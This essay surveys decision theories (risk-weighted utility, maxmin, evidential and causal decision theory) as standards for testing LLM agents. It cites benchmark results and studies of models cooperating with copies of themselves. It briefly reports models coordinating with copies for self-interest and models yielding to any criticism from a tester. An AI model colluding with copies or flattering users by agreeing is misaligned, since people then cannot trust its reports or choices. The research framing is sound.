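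Each of these choices is consistent with SEU by itself, because the prize was always on red. A model that assigns red a probability below a half in the unknown urn should pick the known urn. A model that assigns red and black equal probabilities is indifferent, and may always pick the known urn to break the tie. To rule out both explanations, a tester could ask again with the prize on black, and pay $31 instead of $30 on the unknown urn. A model that still picks the known urn both times violates SEU, because at least one colour must have a probability of a half or more, but it could still satisfy maxmin. The same model would imitate people badly, because its choices hardly vary while people differ from one another.

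Maxmin still rules out some patterns of choice, and researchers can test for it directly. Andrews points to methods for checking whether a finite set of choices fits SEU or one of its ambiguity-averse alternatives. Economists have already applied these methods to people's investment choices.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

In the Allais choices the probabilities are known, so maxmin doesn't help. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed another rule, risk-weighted expected utility, which she defended at length in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For three outcomes, the value is

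u(worst) + r(p)[u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(q)[u(best) − u(middle)],

where p is the chance of at least the middle outcome and q is the chance of the best one. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements that it might not get. The table uses this function, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
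|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 10% $5 million, 89% $1 million, 1% nothing | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| C: 11% $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| D: 10% $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.20 | 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 |

With these utilities, an expected-utility agent picks B and D, while a risk-weighted agent picks A and D, as many people do. For the risk-weighted agent, the 1% chance of nothing in B lowers the weight on the first million from 1 to 0.9801, and this loss is larger than the gain from the small chance of $5 million. In the second pair, both chances of winning are small, and the larger prize matters more.

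Buchak argues that expected utility leaves out something an agent can reasonably care about. Two investors might agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, but disagree about whether a good chance of a large gain makes up for a small chance of ruin. Expected utility can represent this disagreement only by giving them different utilities for the outcomes, even if they value the money the same way.

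The main objection to risk-weighted utility comes from choices made in stages. In the two-stage Allais draw with a fixed prize of $1 million, the agent prefers lottery A to B, so it plans to take the million rather than K (a 10/11 chance of $5 million). But once it has drawn one of the first 11 tickets, K is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, while the million is worth 1. So it takes K and ends up with B, the lottery it considered worse. To avoid this, it must bind itself in advance or, like Machina's agent, keep counting prizes it can no longer win. Anyone who finds that unreasonable has good reason to reject risk-weighted utility.

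The rule still excludes some choices. If r curves upwards, as p² does, an agent that follows the rule cannot choose both B and C, whatever its utilities. If the tester allows any r, even this restriction disappears, so it matters whether the tester specifies the shape of r beforehand.

A third analysis, which Helzner attributes to the philosopher Isaac Levi, explains the Allais choices by giving up completeness instead of independence. On a scale where nothing is 0 and $5 million is 1, both choices depend on whether the agent's utility for $1 million is above 10/11. If that utility is unsettled, somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95 for instance, the agent has no definite ranking of either pair, so it may pick A and D. Levi read Ellsberg's choices in a similar way. A tester who reports that a model "violates independence" because it picked A and D has therefore chosen one analysis over another.

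### When a choice is evidence about the payoffs

Expected utility requires a probability for each relevant state of the world, and the states have to be independent of what the agent does. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of course notes, shows why with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states and concludes that not studying is better in both, because it leaves more time for fun. The student overlooks that studying makes passing more likely.

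Independence can mean that the choice has no causal effect on the state, or that the choice provides no evidence about the state. These usually go together, but not in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A predictor examines someone and predicts whether they will take only an opaque box or also take a transparent box containing $1,000. It puts $1 million in the opaque box if it predicts that they will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The person knows how this works and chooses after the contents of the boxes are fixed.

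Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given the choice. If the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice people make, then on average

- one box pays R × $1,000,000
- both boxes pay (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

At an accuracy R of 90%, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. By this calculation, one box is better whenever R is above 0.5005. Causal decision theory (CDT) instead uses the probability q that the million is already there, since the choice can't change it. One box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and both are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

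The vNM axioms can't settle this disagreement because they constrain preferences between lotteries, and the two theories match the same choice to different lotteries. An evidential agent and a causal agent could have identical utilities, satisfy every axiom, and still take different boxes.

People who take one box tend to leave with far more money, but a friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) observes that many theorists have strong opinions about which theory is best for this problem without specifying how to measure performance. Taking one box is better if the measure is the average winnings of the people who follow each theory, but taking both is better if the measure is how close people came to the most they could have won with the boxes as they were.

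Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that it is rational to take both boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns and is only fairly accurate. Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. The person then couldn't tell whether they were the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice affects what goes into the box, so even CDT would favour taking one box. Simulating a person this way is far beyond current technology, but a tester can easily run a copy of a language model on the same prompt before filling the box.

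### A benchmark that leaves some answers open

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues dealt with this disagreement in DTBench, their 2024 dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, by separating two kinds of question. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the dataset has 407 "capability" questions with objectively correct answers and 130 "attitude" questions without them. A capability question might ask what an evidential agent would do in some situation, and an attitude question might ask whether to take one box. The capability score leaves out the attitude questions, but researchers record how often a model's answers to them agree with EDT.

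*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. Models can therefore become almost perfect at applying the rival theories without this settling which one they should follow.

Whether EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem depends on the size of the prize and the predictor's accuracy. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, found that seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, would take one box. When the author reduced the $1 million prize to $1,001, only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. The author suggests that models that switch weren't reasoning from principle, but EDT also recommends switching if the predictor is right 99% of the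 time, because one box then pays about $991 on average and both pay about $1,010. Grok 4 calculated roughly these figures and still took one box. Since EDT and CDT agree at that accuracy, a tester could mark Grok's answer wrong without choosing between the two theories. The question would have to state the accuracy, though, because EDT favors one box if the predictor is never wrong.

Attitude scores can also mislead. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* includes a question about whether an AI assistant must warn its user after noticing that a program will teach another AI to behave more like a causal agent than an evidential one. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone could prefer EDT and still think the assistant has no duty to warn the user.

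### Cooperating with a similar agent

LLMs can face a version of Newcomb's problem when they deal with copies of themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, a causal agent defects because defecting gives it a better outcome whatever the other player does. An evidential agent may cooperate with a copy because its own choice is strong evidence of what the copy will do.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine LLMs how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. It was the only model that always chose correctly by the causal standard, but by the evidential standard it failed at the high similarity levels where those six succeeded. Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly by both standards. It cooperated 70% of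 the time at 80% similarity but never at higher levels, where an evidential agent has the most reason to cooperate.

Even a tester who accepts EDT would need to assume what similarity implies about the other player's choice before grading choices at the levels in between. The usual payoffs are 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. If 60% similarity means a 60% chance that the other player makes the same choice, the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 2.6 for defecting, and cooperating is better only above about 71% similarity. But in their reasoning, the models more often assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect. At 60% similarity, the expected payoff for cooperating is then still 1.8, but defecting yields only 1, and cooperating is better above about 33%.

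The models' reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. They treated maximizing their own payoff as important throughout and rarely mentioned the players' total welfare.

Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models tend to favour EDT. This is weak evidence that EDT is correct, because training can move a model's attitude in either direction. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. The training rewarded answers that scored above their group's average. If a share c of the group cooperates, a cooperator gets 2c − 1 on average and a defector gets 2c, so the training always favours defectors, even though the group's average score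 is c and falls as cooperation does.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The set-up was artificial, and the researchers don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training. But the result shows that developers who reward agents for outscoring their copies may be unintentionally choosing a decision theory for them.

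### When thinking has a cost

Expected utility theory doesn't account for the effort of working out what to choose. Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people don't have the time or computing power to find the best option, and described agents that stop searching when they find one that is good enough. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a related standard called resource rationality, which applies to the agent's procedure for choosing rather than to each choice. The best procedure is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the value of the time and computation it uses.

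Suppose an agent is searching for a hotel. Each one is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the client beyond its price, and checking one costs $2 in time and computing. If the best hotel so far is worth v, one more check improves on it by an average of

(100 − v)²/200.

This equals $2 when v is 80, so the agent should book the first hotel worth at least $80. On average it will check five hotels, spend $10 and find one worth $90. Checking a hundred would usually turn up one worth about $99, but would cost $200.

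A tester gives this agent links to two hotels, one worth $85 and the other $95. The agent opens the first link and books that hotel, because opening the second would cost $2 and gain only about $1.13 on average. If the tester swaps the links, the agent books the other hotel. Its choices don't fit any ranking of the hotels, yet no other procedure would serve the client better on average. The agent maximises expected utility when it picks a procedure, but the choices that result break the axioms.

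This defence doesn't cover every inconsistency. Tak and colleagues tested completeness by swapping two options within one short prompt. A model reads the whole prompt anyway, so it saves little by ignoring the second option. It is also easy to make almost any mistake look efficient by assuming that avoiding it would take too many resources. A tester should set these assumptions beforehand, and check whether the agent makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher or computing takes fewer resources.

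*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) compares an LLM's answers with those of an ideal responder, which is always right on maths problems, and calls the difference in utility a failure of rationality. Longer reasoning narrowed the gap, but by less and less. Lieder and Griffiths's standard also counts the time and computation that reasoning uses, so by that standard a model should stop before the gap closes. A further page of reasoning that would raise the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 91% is worth writing only if the correct answer is worth more than 100 times what the page costs.

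### Whose preferences should a test use?

An AI agent usually acts for someone else, so a test has to specify whose preferences its choices should fit. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models given no instructions about goals tended to maximise expected money. When Qwen3-4B chose between a certain sum and a gamble, it switched sharply to the gamble as soon as the gamble's average payoff exceeded the certain sum.

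The certain sums ranged from $10 to $100, and risk neutrality suits almost any client at that scale. For example, a client with $5,000 and logarithmic utility is better off with a 40% chance of $288 than with a certain $100, and a risk-neutral agent would make the same choice. If both amounts are a hundred times larger, the gamble still has the higher average payoff, but the client is much better off with the certain $10,000. An agent that stayed risk-neutral by default would then choose badly for the client. A test for financial agents should therefore describe the client, include both small and large sums, and judge the choices by the client's attitude to risk.

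An LLM that stands in for people in a social experiment should show ambiguity aversion, framing effects and circular preferences about as often as people do. Tak and colleagues point out that this goal conflicts with making a model consistent, and their results show how hard it is to imitate people well. Sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity, but Qwen3-4B became slightly more averse when a prompt told it to act sad. Altering the model's internal activity to produce sadness did make it less averse, as in people. That change is an improvement by the standard of imitation, but under SEU it is an improvement only if the model was violating SEU beforehand.

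Some agents act for several people. Suppose three flatmates share an assistant that settles their purchases by majority vote. A majority can prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea even though each flatmate's own ranking is transitive. The assistant then has circular preferences because it represents the flatmates faithfully. The voting rule causes the cycle, not faulty reasoning, but a clever trader could still exploit it to take the flatmates' money, so the assistant needs a rule for breaking the cycle.

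Andrews recommends testing coherence only within a role, because a model's choices in different roles don't have to fit together. But Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models a professional persona, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made their purchases violate GARP considerably more. If those violations occur within a single persona, a change of role can't excuse them.

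### The case for a stated, conditional standard

Some researchers doubt that any theory of this kind is the right basis for judging AI. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that rational choice theory is a poor model of what people value, since their values may not reduce to one ranking of outcomes. They also denied that a capable AI system has to maximise expected utility, partly because it can have incomplete preferences without being exploited. They proposed judging an AI system by norms that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. The people the system affects would have to agree on those norms.

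This objection has consequences for testing. If a client has never said whether she prefers the mountains to Rome, a good travel assistant asks her. A test that accepts only "A", "B" or "Indifferent" would count the assistant's question as a failure of completeness. Role norms can also conflict with continuity, because a medical assistant should perhaps refuse to sell patients' records at any price. But the norms for most roles require some consistency. A client whose assistant reverses its advice when she rewords a question has reason to complain, whatever theory of value she holds.

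Helzner and Andrews both use SEU without claiming that it is the only correct standard. Helzner argues that if someone adopts SEU, a careful measure of how closely an agent follows it is useful, but the measure can't show that SEU was the right choice. Andrews accepts that SEU may be too narrow, because it rules out ambiguity aversion and needs that depend on circumstances, and suggests weaker axioms where those seem reasonable.

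Replacing the standard changes what a score means. Helzner regards maxmin as a rival norm, so a score based on it would still measure how well an agent chooses by that norm. Prospect theory instead describes how people respond to gains and losses, so a high score based on it would show only that the agent behaves as people do. Levi's theory doesn't fit Helzner's measure, because it allows options that the agent can't compare and so doesn't give each option a single value.

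Stating the standard also helps separate two kinds of failure. Helzner borrows a distinction from Levi between the standard an agent is committed to and how well it performs. Someone who makes a mistake in addition hasn't rejected arithmetic. Similarly, an agent that makes the Allais choices may be trying to maximise expected utility and failing, or it may be following Buchak's rule successfully. We can't always tell which from its choices alone, but we might be able to from how it responds when shown that they conflict with expected utility. Savage made the Allais choices himself, then worked through the table of tickets, concluded that he had made a mistake, and changed one of his choices. Allais saw the same conflict and kept his choices.

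A tester could show a language model its two choices and the argument that they conflict, then ask whether it would change either. Models often give in to any criticism, so the tester should show some copies the argument for independence and others Buchak's reply. If the model gives up its choices whichever argument it sees, it is probably just agreeing with the tester, and neither answer reveals much about its standard.
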